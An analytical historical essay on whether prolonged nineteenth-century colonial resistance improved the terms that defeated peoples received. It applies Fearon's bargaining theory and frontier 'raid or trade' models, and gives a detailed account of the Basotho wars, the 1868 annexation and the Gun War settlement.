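# What prolonged colonial resistance won for the defeated

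## Which wars are compared, and what counts as a gain for the defeated?

During the nineteenth century, European states and the colonies and republics founded by European settlers brought most of Africa, the Pacific, the Caucasus and the North American interior under their rule. Many of the peoples there fought back, some for decades before they lost their independence. Historians used to treat these wars as heroic but futile. Boahen (1990), in *Africa under Colonial Domination 1880-1935*, a volume of UNESCO's history of the continent, describes how that view gave way from the 1960s on. Africans could resist the conquest because the continent was large and Europe sent few men, but they could not reverse it because Europeans now had railways, steamships and far better guns. Some of those who revolted improved their position by doing so.

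Testing that last claim means deciding which wars to compare and what counts as an improvement. Prolonged resistance is armed or organised refusal of foreign rule that lasts years or decades. It includes the pauses between wars, as well as armed withdrawal behind a border. Māori leaders in New Zealand's King Country closed their territory to Europeans, though according to Te Ara's *King Country region* they still traded across the border and occasionally received officials. Terms are whatever the conqueror grants or promises when the fighting ends, whether by treaty, amnesty, proclamation or practice.

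Five conflicts supply the main evidence. The Caucasus takes up two rows because Russia treated its eastern and western peoples so differently.

| People | Opponent | Years | Formal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basotho (Basutoland, now Lesotho) | Orange Free State, a republic of Dutch-speaking Boer settlers; later the Cape Colony | 1858–1868, with pauses; 1880–1881 | Britain annexed the country in 1868, passed it to the Cape in 1871 and took it back in 1884 |
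| Māori of the King Country | British and colonial troops in New Zealand | 1863–1864, then a closed border until the early 1880s | Confiscation in neighbouring Waikato; the King Country reopened without recognised self-government |
| Aceh, in northern Sumatra | The Netherlands | 1873–1904, with guerrilla fighting afterwards | Annexation, with Dutch rule through hereditary chiefs |
| Dagestan and Chechnya | Russia | About 1829–1859 | Annexation under military government; customary courts survived in Dagestan |
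| Circassia | Russia | About 1763–1864, with long pauses | Annexation; expulsion of most of the population to the Ottoman Empire |
| Lakota, with Cheyenne and Arapaho allies | United States | 1866–1868; 1876–1877 | A treaty in 1868 reserved land for them; Congress took the Black Hills in 1877 |

These wars differ in type. Campaigning in Aceh lasted three decades, while the Lakota fought two short wars eight years apart. In the King Country, resistance consisted mostly of keeping people out. The Waitangi Tribunal (2018), the commission that investigates Māori claims against the Crown, says this lasted an unprecedented 20 years.

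Basutoland is a borderline case. The Basotho came close to losing everything to the Orange Free State in 1867 and 1868, but they did not lose their last war, the Gun War of 1880–81 against the Cape Colony. The article *General Gordon in Basutoland* describes them as still undefeated in open combat when the British governor stepped in to arbitrate. Eldredge (2007) recounts in *Power in Colonial Africa* that the Basotho debated complete independence once the Cape had decided to withdraw, but a majority preferred to stay under the British Crown because they feared the neighbouring Boers. They belong in the comparison because they did lose their independence, but their terms should not be taken as typical of what beaten peoples received.

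### What a conqueror could impose

Annexation formally makes a territory part of another state's possessions. A protectorate stays formally separate, but an outside power controls its foreign relations and often much else. Writers often blur the two. South African History Online's *Basutoland now Lesotho becomes British territory* says that the country became a protectorate on 12 March 1868. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a member of the House of Commons asked eight days later whether the government had extended British protection to the Basotho. The minister, Charles Adderley, replied that it certainly had not, and said that it had authorised talks about annexing the territory to the colony of Natal.

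The distinction affected what the Basotho could later claim. The governor's proclamation of March 1868 made them British subjects and their land British territory, but whether Britain had agreed to any terms was still disputed seventy years later. When a member of Parliament asked in 1937 whether the proclamation amounted to a compact that bound Britain to protect the Basotho and their lands, the government answered that it knew of no such compact and that the annexation had been unconditional (Hansard, 1937). Eldredge, by contrast, writes of imperial promises in 1868 to protect the country's sovereignty, which the Cape Colony later did not feel bound to keep.

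Indirect rule is government by a foreign power through local rulers who keep their offices, courts and part of their revenue. It could exist in either an annexed territory or a protectorate. Frederick Lugard, the British high commissioner in Northern Nigeria, developed it into a doctrine between 1900 and 1907, and Boahen describes how it worked. In theory, a British Resident advised the emir and did not give orders. Courts under African judges applied customary law, except where it clashed with basic English practice. A "native treasury" received back a percentage of the district's taxes, and the emir used it to draw his own income and pay his officials.

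Scholars disagree about how much power indirect rule left in local hands. Lawrence (2016), in *Colonial Approaches to Governance in the Periphery*, a draft paper on French Algeria, contrasts two positions. The political scientist John Gerring and colleagues treat indirect rule as power-sharing with elites who were already strong. Mahmood Mamdani, a scholar of colonial government, argues that the colonial state made its chosen chiefs powerful, and often more oppressive than their predecessors. Lawrence thinks both are right about some places and would measure the power of local rulers case by case instead of building it into the definition of indirect rule. That seems safer. The Belgians borrowed Lugard's methods for the Congo, yet by Boahen's figures recognised chiefdoms there fell from 6,095 in 1917 to 1,212 in 1938. We learn rather little from the fact that a people "kept its chiefs" unless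 we also know who could dismiss them, who tried cases and where the taxes went.

Confiscation is the taking of land as punishment for fighting or alleged rebellion. New Zealand's parliament legislated for it in 1863, and the government then took much of the Waikato tribes' land. Confiscation differs in law from cession, where a people signs land away in a treaty, and from purchase, although selling land with an army nearby may have felt much like having it confiscated.

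Who wanted the land mattered as much as the legal form. An imperial government ruled from the conquering state's capital, paid for much of the soldiering and had other uses for its money. A settler government answered mainly to immigrants who wanted the land, and it could hope that someone else would pay for the war. In 1837, the *Report of the Parliamentary Select Committee on Aboriginal Tribes (British Settlements)* advised that the executive should be responsible for protecting native peoples. A colonial governor answered to London, whereas an elected colonial legislature would answer to the settlers.

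The United States had a version of the same split between Washington and the individual states. In *United States v. Kagama* (1886), the U.S. Supreme Court said that the people of the states around the tribes were "often their deadliest enemies", and that the tribes owed the states no allegiance and got no protection from them. But the court also held that Congress could govern the tribes by its own statutes instead of by treaty, which left them with no say in the rules. In 1882, when the Cape could not restore its authority over the Basotho, the imperial government in London still refused to take the territory over, according to *General Gordon in Basutoland*. The split between capital and colony gave a resisting people another government to appeal to, though that government might refuse to hear them.

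### Four kinds of gain

Asking whether resistance "worked" runs together several results that need separate answers.

One measure of what the defeated gained is whether the victor pardoned, pensioned, exiled or killed their leaders and fighters. The Ndebele and Shona rising against Cecil Rhodes's chartered company in Southern Rhodesia, which began in 1896, ended differently for the two peoples. Rhodes negotiated with the Ndebele. According to Boahen, the company feared that a long war would bankrupt it or lead the British government to take the colony away, so Rhodes gave six of the rebel chiefs official posts, assigned them land and handed out 2.3 million kilograms of grain. The Shona fought on under many separate chiefs, whom the company defeated one at a time. Its men blindfolded and shot the chief Makoni, and a court sentenced the spirit mediums Nehanda and Kagubi to hang.

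Political autonomy is separate from the fate of individuals. It concerns who appoints rulers, judges disputes and spends taxes, and how far those powers depend on the conqueror's goodwill. *Main trunk railway land grab exposed* (Waatea News, 2018) reports that King Country leaders asked for this autonomy in the 1880s under the name *mana whakahaere*, meaning authority and self-determination over their territories, and that the Crown refused.

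Land needs to be counted separately, by quality as well as acreage. Survival does too, first of the population and then of its law, religion and language. A people's law can last long after they lose independence. In 1903 a council of Basotho wrote down the laws they believed their founding king, Moshoeshoe, had observed. Eldredge notes that the chiefs' courts applied this code for decades, until the British High Court ruled in 1942 that it was only advisory.

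The 1868 settlement in Basutoland, for example, was a success if judged by autonomy but not if judged by land. The chiefs stayed in office, but the country had lost most of its earlier territory. South African History Online notes that this included the fertile farmland west of the Caledon River, which went to the Boers.

A gain for a leader was also not necessarily a gain for the people. Basotho chiefs had always taken labour and taxes from their subjects, and Eldredge finds that colonial rule increased their power to do so. In 1898, during a drought and famine, the British also doubled the hut tax, though they delayed collecting the increase until the following year. Commoners could reasonably have concluded that the bargain had preserved the chiefs at their expense. Yet the chieftainship remained popular, which is some reason to think that ordinary Basotho valued having their own rulers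 even when those rulers took more from them.

### Three yardsticks

Whether the defeated gained anything depends on what the settlement is compared with. The natural starting point is what the conqueror offered before the war, or what it had already conceded. In a letter of 1858, reproduced in Fordham University's historical sources, Moshoeshoe recalled that a British governor, Sir George Napier, had marked out his boundaries in a treaty some sixteen years earlier and that he was to be ruler within them. The settlement of 1868 was a severe loss compared with that treaty, but a rescue compared with his position at the start of 1868, when he was in danger of being completely overrun, as John Osborne puts it in a short chronology for Dickinson College. It is not obvious which date is the right one to use.

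Pre-war offers are also an unreliable baseline. In 1888 the Ndebele king Lobengula granted Rhodes's agents a monopoly of the minerals in his country, in return for £100 a month, 1,000 rifles and 100,000 cartridges. According to Boahen, the agents also agreed to Lobengula's oral conditions that no more than ten white miners would come at a time, and that they would obey his laws and fight for him if he needed them. None of these conditions went into the document, so none was enforceable. A historian who took the oral version as the offer would conclude that the Ndebele lost generous terms by fighting, but it is doubtful that anyone meant to honour those terms. Also, if a people was already known for fighting, the first offer may have been high for that reason, and comparing the final terms with it would understate the value of being able to fight.

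One can instead compare peoples who fought with peoples in a similar position who did not fight, or fought less. Clear-cut cases are scarce. Boahen reports that virtually every sort of African society resisted at some point. *Rethinking Resistance* (Abbink, de Bruijn and van Walraven, 2003) traces how historians came to see resistance and collaboration as alternative strategies for defending the same interests, rather than as the marks of two different sorts of people. Some pursued both at once. The Basotho, for example, are hard to classify because their paramount chief, Letsie, proclaimed his loyalty to the British during the Gun War while his brother and his sons led the rebel troops.

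A deeper problem is that the peoples who fought for a long time already differed from those who were defeated quickly. A well-organised state could field an army for years and, when it finally lost, still offer the conqueror a working administration that collected taxes and kept order. Gerring and colleagues, in Lawrence's summary, argue that colonial powers were more likely to rule indirectly where state-like authority already existed. Long wars and local self-government would then occur together even if fighting had no effect on the terms, and an observer would wrongly credit the war with what the state's strength had produced. Geography could create the same false link, because mountains prolong wars and also have less of the farmland that settlers want.

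This bias may not always make resistance look more effective than it was. Boahen describes several southern African kings, among them Kgama of the Ngwato and Lewanika of the Lozi, who sought British protection because they were weak, with rivals at home and Zulu, Ndebele or Boer raiders on their borders. They won imperial protection against the settlers without a long war, so weakness did not always mean bad terms. Military endurance and political organisation did not always go together either. The historian John Thornton, whom Boahen cites, thought stateless societies were better able to resist than states. Such societies could be very hard to conquer and yet have no single ruler who could sign a treaty for all of them.

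The choice of cases also distorts the comparison. A list of prolonged resisters omits peoples who were crushed in a few months, even those who meant to fight for thirty years, so it leaves out some of the worst results of deciding to fight.

The last measure is how long the terms lasted, which guards against counting promises that the stronger side broke as soon as it could. The result depends on which gain is measured. In Basutoland, British rule through the chiefs continued until independence in 1966, but Eldredge dates the end of Basotho self-sufficiency in food to the drought of 1903. After that the country depended permanently on imported food and on the wages of men who worked on the farms of the Orange Free State and in the mines of Kimberley and the Transvaal.

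## Why would a power that is winning offer terms?

A colonial power that expected to win often offered terms instead of fighting on until it could take everything and grant nothing. Continuing the war would have cost money and killed more of its soldiers, and by settling it could use some of what it saved for concessions to the people it was fighting. The political scientist James Fearon made the general argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so both would do better to agree beforehand on the outcome the war would produce. A theory of war therefore has to explain why they fail to agree. Fearon was asking why wars begin, but his reasoning also applies during a war, since a settlement would still spare both sides the losses of further fighting.

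### The bargaining range

Fearon describes war as a costly lottery. Two sides dispute a prize, such as a territory. The attacker has some chance of winning the whole prize; otherwise the defender keeps it. Each side pays its own costs whoever wins. War is therefore worth, to each side, its chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus its costs. Because both sides have costs, these two amounts always add up to less than the value of the prize, which leaves room for a deal. The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to continued war.

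Suppose that the country is worth 100, the conqueror has a 0.9 probability of winning it, and fighting would lose the conqueror 15 and the defender 10, whoever wins. War is then worth an average of 90 − 15 = 75 to the conqueror and 10 − 10 = 0 to the defender. Any settlement that leaves the defender with between 0 and 25 is better than war for both sides, so the conqueror would give up a fifth of the country to avoid fighting, even though it would probably win.

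Now suppose resistance shows that war would cost the conqueror 30. War is then worth only 60 to it, and the most it would concede rises to 40, even though it is as likely to win as before. Later the conqueror builds a railway and buys better guns, which raise its chance of winning to 0.98 and cut its cost to 5. War is now worth 93, and it would concede at most 7.

| Stage | Conqueror's chance of winning | Conqueror's cost | Value of war to the conqueror | Most it would concede |
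|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the outset | 0.90 | 15 | 75 | 25 |
| After costly resistance | 0.90 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| After the conqueror grows stronger | 0.98 | 5 | 93 | 7 |

Fearon's model measures the costs of war relative to the stakes. If a gold discovery doubles the prize's value to the conqueror but the war still costs 15, war is worth 165 out of 200. The conqueror would then concede at most 17.5 per cent of the prize instead of 25 per cent. A people could therefore be offered a smaller share because its land had become more valuable, even if the military position had not changed.

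The scale also stops at zero, where the defender loses all the disputed land. Colonial wars could end worse than that, because the victor might also expel or kill the population. A people that fears this may accept very poor terms.

The range limits the possible terms but doesn't determine which terms the two sides reach. In Fearon's simplest version, the conqueror knows everything and makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand. It leaves the defender exactly what war is worth to the defender, which is 0 in the first example whether the conqueror's own cost is 15 or 30. Raising the conqueror's cost therefore raises the most it would concede, but not necessarily what it does concede. To benefit, the defender needs some bargaining power, such as the ability to hold out for a better offer or to turn to another buyer or protector.

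In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the U.S. Supreme Court held that only the United States could acquire Indian land, by purchase or a just war. The legal scholar Eric Kades argues in his article *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000) that this rule kept prices low by stopping buyers from bidding against each other.

### What fighting reveals

Fearon finds two persuasive reasons why rational opponents fail to reach a bargain that would suit both. One is private information combined with a motive to lie about it. A people knows better than its enemy how long it is prepared to fight. The conqueror has no reason to believe what it says about this, because an irresolute people would also claim to be determined if that brought better terms. Fearon proves that, in his model, announcements that carry no penalty for bluffing change neither the demand nor the risk of war.

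A defender's resolve is harder to fake in battle. Suppose the conqueror cannot tell whether war would cost the defender 10 or only 2. A defender with a cost of 2 values war at 8, so it will refuse anything less. The conqueror can offer 8, which either kind of defender would accept, and keep 92 of the 100 at stake. Or it can offer nothing, which gives it all 100 if the defender yields and a war worth 75 if the defender fights. Offering nothing is the better gamble unless the chance of facing the tougher defender exceeds 32 per cent. If the conqueror's own cost of war rises from 15 to 30, that threshold drops to 20 per cent. Here a higher cost to the conqueror does improve the terms, because it loses more if it demands too much and the defender fights.

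The main reason to think that long resistance could help the defenders is that each year of fighting gives the conqueror more evidence that they are tough, and a better idea of how hard it will be to win. Fearon names the Chechens and the Finns as examples of small peoples who might fight a losing war to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate. That reputation may help them in a later dispute, after they have lost the war.

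It is unclear how readily leaders learn this way. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis lowered their estimate of their chances of winning because the other side refused to back down, although they often revised their view of its willingness to fight. Leaders probably learn more from years of failed campaigns than from a few weeks of diplomacy.

A long war can also worsen the terms a defender gets, most directly by exhausting it. If the tougher defender runs short of food and fighters, and its losses from fighting on rise from 2 to 10, the least it will accept falls from 8 to 0. A long war may also harden opinion in the conquering country. Ministers have less to gain from settling if they would lose office for making peace with people who had killed soldiers or settlers.

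The conqueror also has a reputation to protect. Suppose that generous terms for one people would encourage others to fight, and that those wars would cost the conqueror 20. That adds 20 to the cost of settling, so the most it would concede in the first example falls from 25 to 5. This should matter more to an empire with many restless subjects than to a small republic with one hostile neighbour. A people might do best to settle after it had shown what it would cost to beat but before it was exhausted, though it is hard to see how anyone could have recognised that moment at the time.

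### Why good terms may not last

Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem, the difficulty of trusting a promise that the stronger side will later be able and tempted to break. Suppose the two sides settle after the damaging resistance in the example, and the defender keeps 30. The conqueror then grows stronger. Honouring the settlement gives it 70, while a new war would be worth 93. War is now worth 2 − 10 = −8 to the defender, so the defender would accept almost any revision. The conqueror may not have to fight, as when Congress took the Black Hills from the Lakota nine years after a treaty had reserved them.

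This can happen even if nobody lied. In Fearon's version, both sides understand each other's motives perfectly, and the stronger side may intend to keep the agreement when it signs, but it will have different options later.

A defender who foresees this may reject terms that look generous. Suppose that a country yields the same benefit every year, and that its people value next year's benefit at 95 per cent of this year's. Holding the whole country permanently is then worth 20 years' benefit today, so a one-in-ten chance of securing it by fighting now is worth two. If the conqueror will be almost certain to win from next year on, the best peace it can credibly offer is the whole country for one more year and next to nothing afterwards, which is worth about one year's benefit. Fighting now is the better choice as long as the people's losses from war are worth less than the difference, about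 one year's benefit, even though they will probably be defeated. Historians who call such wars futile may be comparing them with a peace that the conqueror could not credibly have offered.

Some concessions themselves shift the balance of power. Fearon cites Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, largely because the Finns expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. Surrendering guns or a mountain pass would likewise help the other side demand more. Terms that leave a people armed and hard to reach should therefore outlast equally generous terms that disarm it.

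An outside enforcer would also help. Fearon compares the problem to that of two gunslingers who would both prefer to live in peace but have no sheriff. In a colony, the imperial government could in principle enforce a promise against the settlers, but there was rarely anyone to enforce one against the imperial government.

### Raid or trade in the United States

*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney 1994) applied similar reasoning to the American frontier. When settlers and a tribe claimed the same land, they could fight over it or negotiate, and the choice depended on which cost less. *Trade or raid* (Candela and Geloso 2020) restates the condition: trade leaves a surplus when fighting costs more than the gains from fighting plus the cost of trading.

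Early American leaders made the same calculation. Kades quotes George Washington advising Congress in 1783 that an Indian war could win only land, which the government could buy for less. Kades also counts only three battles in the conquest of what is now the Midwest, two of which the United States badly lost.

Anderson and McChesney compared how many battles and treaties there were over time. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, a short magazine piece on their argument, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaties ceased. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?* puts the shift earlier, at about 1830.

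Anderson and McChesney's main explanation is the standing army, which grew during the Mexican War of the 1840s and again during the Civil War. Until then, settlers mostly had to fight for Indian land themselves or call out the local militia, which gave them a reason to negotiate. A permanent army moved the cost to taxpayers elsewhere and created a class of professional soldiers "whose personal welfare increases with warfare". Negotiation also became harder at the same time. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains that eastern tribes mostly farmed and had clear rights to land that other tribes respected, while Plains peoples followed the bison and found it difficult to enforce a claim.

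The counts fit this account, but they are weaker evidence than they first appear. Congress ended treaty-making in 1871, so the count of treaties after that date is zero even if the two sides reached other kinds of agreement. A count of battles also ignores their size. According to Access Genealogy, the United States employed 41,122 soldiers in the Florida war of the 1830s, so Washington could pay for a large Indian war before the army expanded. And the army grew while settlers were moving onto the Plains, so the dates alone don't show how much of the change was due to the soldiers.

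Candela and Geloso offer a better test, because they look at settlers who had almost no army. The Acadians, French colonists around the Bay of Fundy, lived at peace with their Mi'kmaq neighbours for more than a century, until the British deported most of the Acadians in 1755. Their government hardly taxed them and would not fight for them, so they would have had to fight and pay for any war themselves. In Quebec, the French Crown sent a regiment of 1,200 men in 1665 to a colony of 3,215 people, and taxpayers across the French empire paid for its campaign against the Mohawks. The contrast supports the argument that who pays for a war affects whether it is fought. But this is a single case, and both the Acadians and the Mi'kmaq made decisions by consensus, which would have made it hard to start a war no matter who paid.

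### Violence before the offer

Kades objects that "raid or trade" is a false dichotomy. American negotiators mixed purchase with bluff, fraud and threats, and disease and the destruction of game had weakened tribes before talks began. Even a tribe that signed a treaty and received payment may not have been free to refuse.

Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo built this objection into a four-step model in their 2020 Washington State University paper, *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*. The settlers first choose a level of violence, which includes threats and disrupting food supplies. The Indigenous people then choose how much to resist. Next, the settlers offer compensation for the land. Finally, the Indigenous people accept or refuse the offer, and refusal leads to all-out war.

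In this model, λ measures the level of violence, starting at 1, and the settlers' chance of winning the war is 1 − 1/λ. The lowest payment that the people will accept for their land is B/(γλ), where B is the value of the land to them and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much they value what the settlers pay with. If B is 50 and γ is 0.5, they would want 100 for the land in a free exchange. At λ = 10 they would accept 10, because refusing means a nine-in-ten chance of losing the land for nothing. The settlers use violence even when they intend to buy, because it lowers the price.

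Resistance reduces the harm that the people suffer and makes violence harder for the settlers, who anticipate this and use less of it. Anything that makes resistance easier, such as the outside activists Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo add to the model, therefore raises the compensation that the settlers end up paying. If the parameters for harm, resilience and the cost of resisting all equal one, halving the cost of resisting cuts violence by about 18 per cent and raises compensation by about 22 per cent.

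The direction of this result follows from the assumptions. Resistance in the model always makes violence more costly and never provokes a reprisal. Both sides know everything and meet only once, so neither can learn from a long war or break a promise afterwards. The model is best read as an explanation of how resistance could raise the price of land when the settlers would rather buy than fight.

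One of the paper's historical examples shows that a winning power can face costs outside battle. In 1864 the army marched some 8,000 Navajo 300 miles to a camp where at least a quarter of the prisoners starved to death. The government let the survivors go home in 1868 because Congress had decided holding them was too expensive.

### Divided sides, racial contempt and land without a price

All of these models simplify who is bargaining. Fearon treats each side as a single actor, though he thinks it very important in practice that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while others bear its costs. In the earlier example, war costs the conqueror 30. If settlers receive the land and taxpayers in the capital bear 25 of that cost, the settlers bear only 5 and would concede at most 15, while a single actor would concede up to 40. The taxpayers gain nothing from the land, so they would welcome almost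 any peace. The terms therefore depend heavily on whether the settlers or the capital decides.

Candela and Geloso see some sign of this in Canada. The British government managed relations with Native peoples there until 1867 and would have had to send the troops for any war. Conflicts were fewer and less intense than in the United States during the same period, and violence increased after Canada became a country. They leave the question for later research.

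The defenders could be just as divided. Kades notes that some tribal leaders could not hold their warriors to an agreement. A conqueror would offer less for a peace that the other side could not enforce among its own people, however hard they were to defeat.

Racial ideology is harder to fit into a calculation of costs. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a polemical essay against federal policy, faults Anderson and McChesney for ignoring the beliefs of the men who ran the army. General John Pope commanded against the Santee Sioux in Minnesota in 1862, in a war that followed the government's failure to pay what it had promised for 24 million acres. He announced that he would treat the Sioux "by no means as people with whom treaties or compromises can be made". If commanders want to destroy a people as an end in itself, or refuse on principle to negotiate with them, there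 may be no bargaining range, however costly the war.

Such contempt surely made terms worse. It explains less well why terms varied, because the same government signed a treaty with the Lakota six years later. Racial ideas may also have followed from the wish for land. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo cite historical work arguing that self-interest first produced discriminatory policies, then racist ideas to justify them.

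The last obstacle to a bargain is that the thing in dispute may be indivisible. Fearon doubts that many disputes are, since the sides can usually add payments or link one issue to another. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that wars over supposedly indivisible things are really commitment problems. Colonial practice partly supports them, since indirect rule divided sovereignty between the conqueror and the chiefs, even though sovereignty seems indivisible.

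Land that a people holds sacred is harder to bargain over. Settlers could easily draw a boundary through it, but the owners might see no value in anything offered in exchange. In Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's model, γ would then be close to zero, and the price the people would accept would exceed what the settlers were willing to pay. The settlers would offer nothing and try to take the land by force.

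## How did the Basotho keep their chiefs, guns and remaining land?

The Basotho made two bargains. In 1868, when they were losing to the Orange Free State, Britain annexed their country before the Boers could finish conquering it. In 1884, after a war the Cape Colony had failed to win, they exchanged Cape rule for direct rule from London. The two bargains therefore support different claims about resistance.

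### Rescue from the Free State

From 1824, Moshoeshoe ruled from Thaba Bosiu, a large, flat-topped mountain with its own water. He won followers by giving land to enemies he had defeated, and he acquired horses and guns after mounted raiders reached the area. South African History Online's *Basotho Wars 1858* describes the heavy losses his cavalry inflicted on a British force in 1852. In 1854, Britain gave up the neighbouring territory because it cost too much to hold, and the Boers there founded the Orange Free State.

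The Orange Free State and the Basotho both claimed the fertile Caledon River valley. The Free State declared war in 1858 but could not take the mountain of Thaba Bosiu. It attacked again in 1865 with new cannon. Its troops seized cattle and destroyed crops, and twice failed to storm the mountain. But by April 1866 the Basotho had run out of food, and Moshoeshoe accepted a peace in which he lost most of his arable land.

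The Free State was slow to distribute this land, and Basotho gradually moved back onto it. After the murder of two white people in June 1867, President Johannes Brand demanded that Moshoeshoe hand over the killers. Moshoeshoe replied that he had never agreed to the new frontier, so the murders had not happened on Free State soil. War resumed in July, and the Boers overran everything except Thaba Bosiu.

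Moshoeshoe had been asking for British protection for years before Britain stepped in. Sympathy for the Basotho was only part of the reason. The colonial authorities pressed London to act because a complete Boer victory would have endangered the Boers' neighbours. According to Hansard, Lord Derby, the colonial secretary, told the House of Lords in 1883 that people in the Cape had feared what would happen if the Free State drove large numbers of warlike people from their homes into the surrounding districts.

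The British government wanted the rescue to cost it nothing. According to Hansard, its plan for Natal to annex the country depended on Basotho taxes covering the expense. But on 12 March 1868 Sir Philip Wodehouse, the governor of the Cape, annexed Basutoland directly to the Crown. In May the minister, Adderley, had still not heard why local officials had moved faster than the government. Direct annexation suited the Basotho, who did not want to join Natal because of its laws against Africans owning guns.

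Thaba Bosiu could not have saved the country by itself, since the Boers could starve the Basotho without capturing it. But while the Basotho held the mountain, the conquest was unfinished, and Moshoeshoe could still ask Wodehouse, on his people's behalf, to make them British subjects. If the Boers had captured Moshoeshoe in 1865, Britain would have had to take the country from a victorious republic. That seems unlikely, since London accepted the Basotho only reluctantly even when they were asking to be annexed.

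Under the Convention of Aliwal North, signed in February 1869, Britain let the Free State keep the land the Boers had already won. This so-called Conquered Territory included much of the best farmland.

### The Cape takes over

The imperial government passed Basutoland to the Cape in 1871. A year later the Cape gained responsible government, meaning that its ministers answered to its own parliament. The governor still formally made the laws for Basutoland, but he now had to follow his ministers' advice. This put the Basotho under a settler government, although they had asked for an imperial one. Nobody formally told them about the change, according to a despatch read in the House of Lords in 1881 and reported in Hansard.

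The Cape had also become responsible for its own security. Kotze, in *Counter-Insurgency in the Cape Colony, 1872*, explains that Britain reserved its two remaining regiments in the colony for imperial purposes. The colony's forces had to deal with five major insurgencies between 1877 and 1882.

The Cape wanted to weaken the chiefs but could afford only a handful of magistrates. It therefore governed through the chiefs while its magistrates took over the chiefs' powers to allocate land, judge disputes and collect fines. Moorosi, chief of the Baphuthi in the far south, was the first to rebel openly. Eldredge traces the quarrel to 1877, when a new magistrate, Hamilton Hope, began hearing cases before Moorosi had introduced him to the people. Hope also banned weapons from public meetings. Moorosi objected that a bull does not leave its horns behind when it goes to pasture. Fighting began in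 1879. Under pressure, Moshoeshoe's son and successor, Letsie, sent men to help the Cape, and Moorosi died when colonial troops stormed his mountain.

The Cape's conduct after this victory gave the Basotho good reason to distrust it. Colonel Charles Griffith, its chief official in Basutoland, had hinted that they would lose Moorosi's district, Quthing, if they did not help suppress the rebellion. They helped, but the Cape still decided to sell the district as farms. In December 1879 Griffith also proclaimed a kind of amnesty for the Baphuthi still in hiding. Ten weeks later he told magistrates to send those who surrendered to forced labour on public works.

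The Cape was meanwhile preparing to disarm the Basotho. Its Peace Preservation Act allowed the governor to order the people of a district to surrender their guns, and he applied it to Basutoland on 6 April 1880. Many men had earned their guns by working in the diamond fields. One colonial official, Major Bell, had issued 4,000 passes to Basotho going there to get guns. A Basotho delegation travelled to Cape Town, but the Cape parliament would not let it speak and voted for disarmament by 37 to 28.

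At a *pitso* (public assembly) in July, one speaker recalled that the San hunters were destroyed once they lost their arrows. The Basotho faced Fearon's commitment problem, and the Cape's treatment of Quthing suggested that it would take more of their land once they were disarmed.

Letsie said he would obey, but his brother Masopha fortified Thaba Bosiu, and Letsie's son and heir, Lerotholi, prepared to fight. Eldredge argues that the chiefs had planned this split. According to the oral traditions of families on both sides, the chiefs agreed that Letsie and his brother Molapo would surrender their guns while the others refused. If the Cape won, it would leave the obedient chiefs in charge of the country, and if the rebels won, they would leave Letsie in place. Letsie did send a few guns to the magistrates, but Lerotholi's men seized them on the road.

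The Basotho had done something similar in 1865, when Molapo made a separate peace with the Free State. He later claimed that his father had told him to do this so that his district could shelter cattle and grow corn. A speaker at the July assembly reminded the audience of this. Sandra Burman, an earlier historian, instead thought that Letsie was sick, indecisive and unwilling to lead a revolt. Separate traditions agree with each other, which supports Eldredge's view, but she recorded her interviews in the 1980s, a century after the events, and families may have preferred to remember a secret plan rather than a divided country.

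### The Gun War and its settlement

Cape troops crossed the border on 13 September 1880, and the Basotho soon besieged the magistrate's headquarters at Mafeteng. In October General Clarke led 1,600 men to relieve it. Basotho horsemen ambushed them at Qalabani, killing 32 and wounding ten. Clarke still reached Mafeteng, but the ambush demoralised an army made up largely of volunteers. Masopha's men burned the main buildings at Maseru, the capital, but could not capture it. Revolts across the mountains in the Transkei drew colonial troops away. Godfrey Lagden, who later governed the territory, wrote that the Basotho still held practically the whole country at the end of the year.

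The South African Military History Society names 173 dead on the colonial side for 1880 and 1881. The financial loss was probably harder for the Cape to bear. Derby put the cost of the war at more than £3 million, and the imperial government would not share it. In March 1880, before the disarmament order, London had warned the Cape that it would send no troops to enforce disarmament. Lord Kimberley, who became colonial secretary soon afterwards, repeated the warning and, according to Hansard, directed that any Cape law on Basotho land must go to London for the Crown's approval. The settlers therefore had to pay for the whole war without knowing whether they could keep any land they won.

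The war was also hard on the Basotho, who needed to bring in their harvest and did so during a short armistice early in 1881. The Cape then gave them 24 hours to accept its terms, and they refused. In April Lerotholi agreed to let the new governor, Sir Hercules Robinson, arbitrate, but would not promise to disarm. Robinson announced his award on 29 April. In a telegram reproduced in Hansard, he called it just and "most generous". It was better for the Basotho than the Cape's earlier demands.

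| Issue | Cape's demands, early 1881 | Robinson's award, April 1881 | Position in 1884 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | Immediate surrender | Owners could keep registered guns for £1 a year each | Basotho kept their guns |
| Rebels | Amnesty, except for three leaders, who would stand trial but not face execution | Amnesty for everyone | Masopha still held Thaba Bosiu |
| Quthing | Cape parliament to decide its future | No confiscation | Still part of Basutoland |
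| Payment | A fine | 5,000 cattle, and compensation for loyal Basotho and traders | 3,000 cattle handed over at once; some loyal Basotho still without their property |
| Ruler | Cape Colony | Cape Colony | Imperial government |

### Why the award failed

Letsie and Lerotholi accepted the award, but Masopha rejected colonial rule on any terms. The Cape had by then withdrawn nearly all its troops and expected Letsie to subdue Masopha, his brother. Letsie prepared an expedition in January 1882 but abandoned it because Masopha was too popular.

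London would not let the Cape leave Basutoland. It agreed instead that, if the Basotho did not comply with the award by 15 March, the Cape could use force, confiscate the land of those who held out and distribute Quthing to colonists who enlisted to fight. The imperial government did not consistently protect Basotho land. Letsie, who was trying to carry out the award, wrote that his people were in despair and that he could not finish the work under such a threat. When the deadline passed, Robinson cancelled the award but did not carry out the threat, and on 6 April he repealed the disarmament order.

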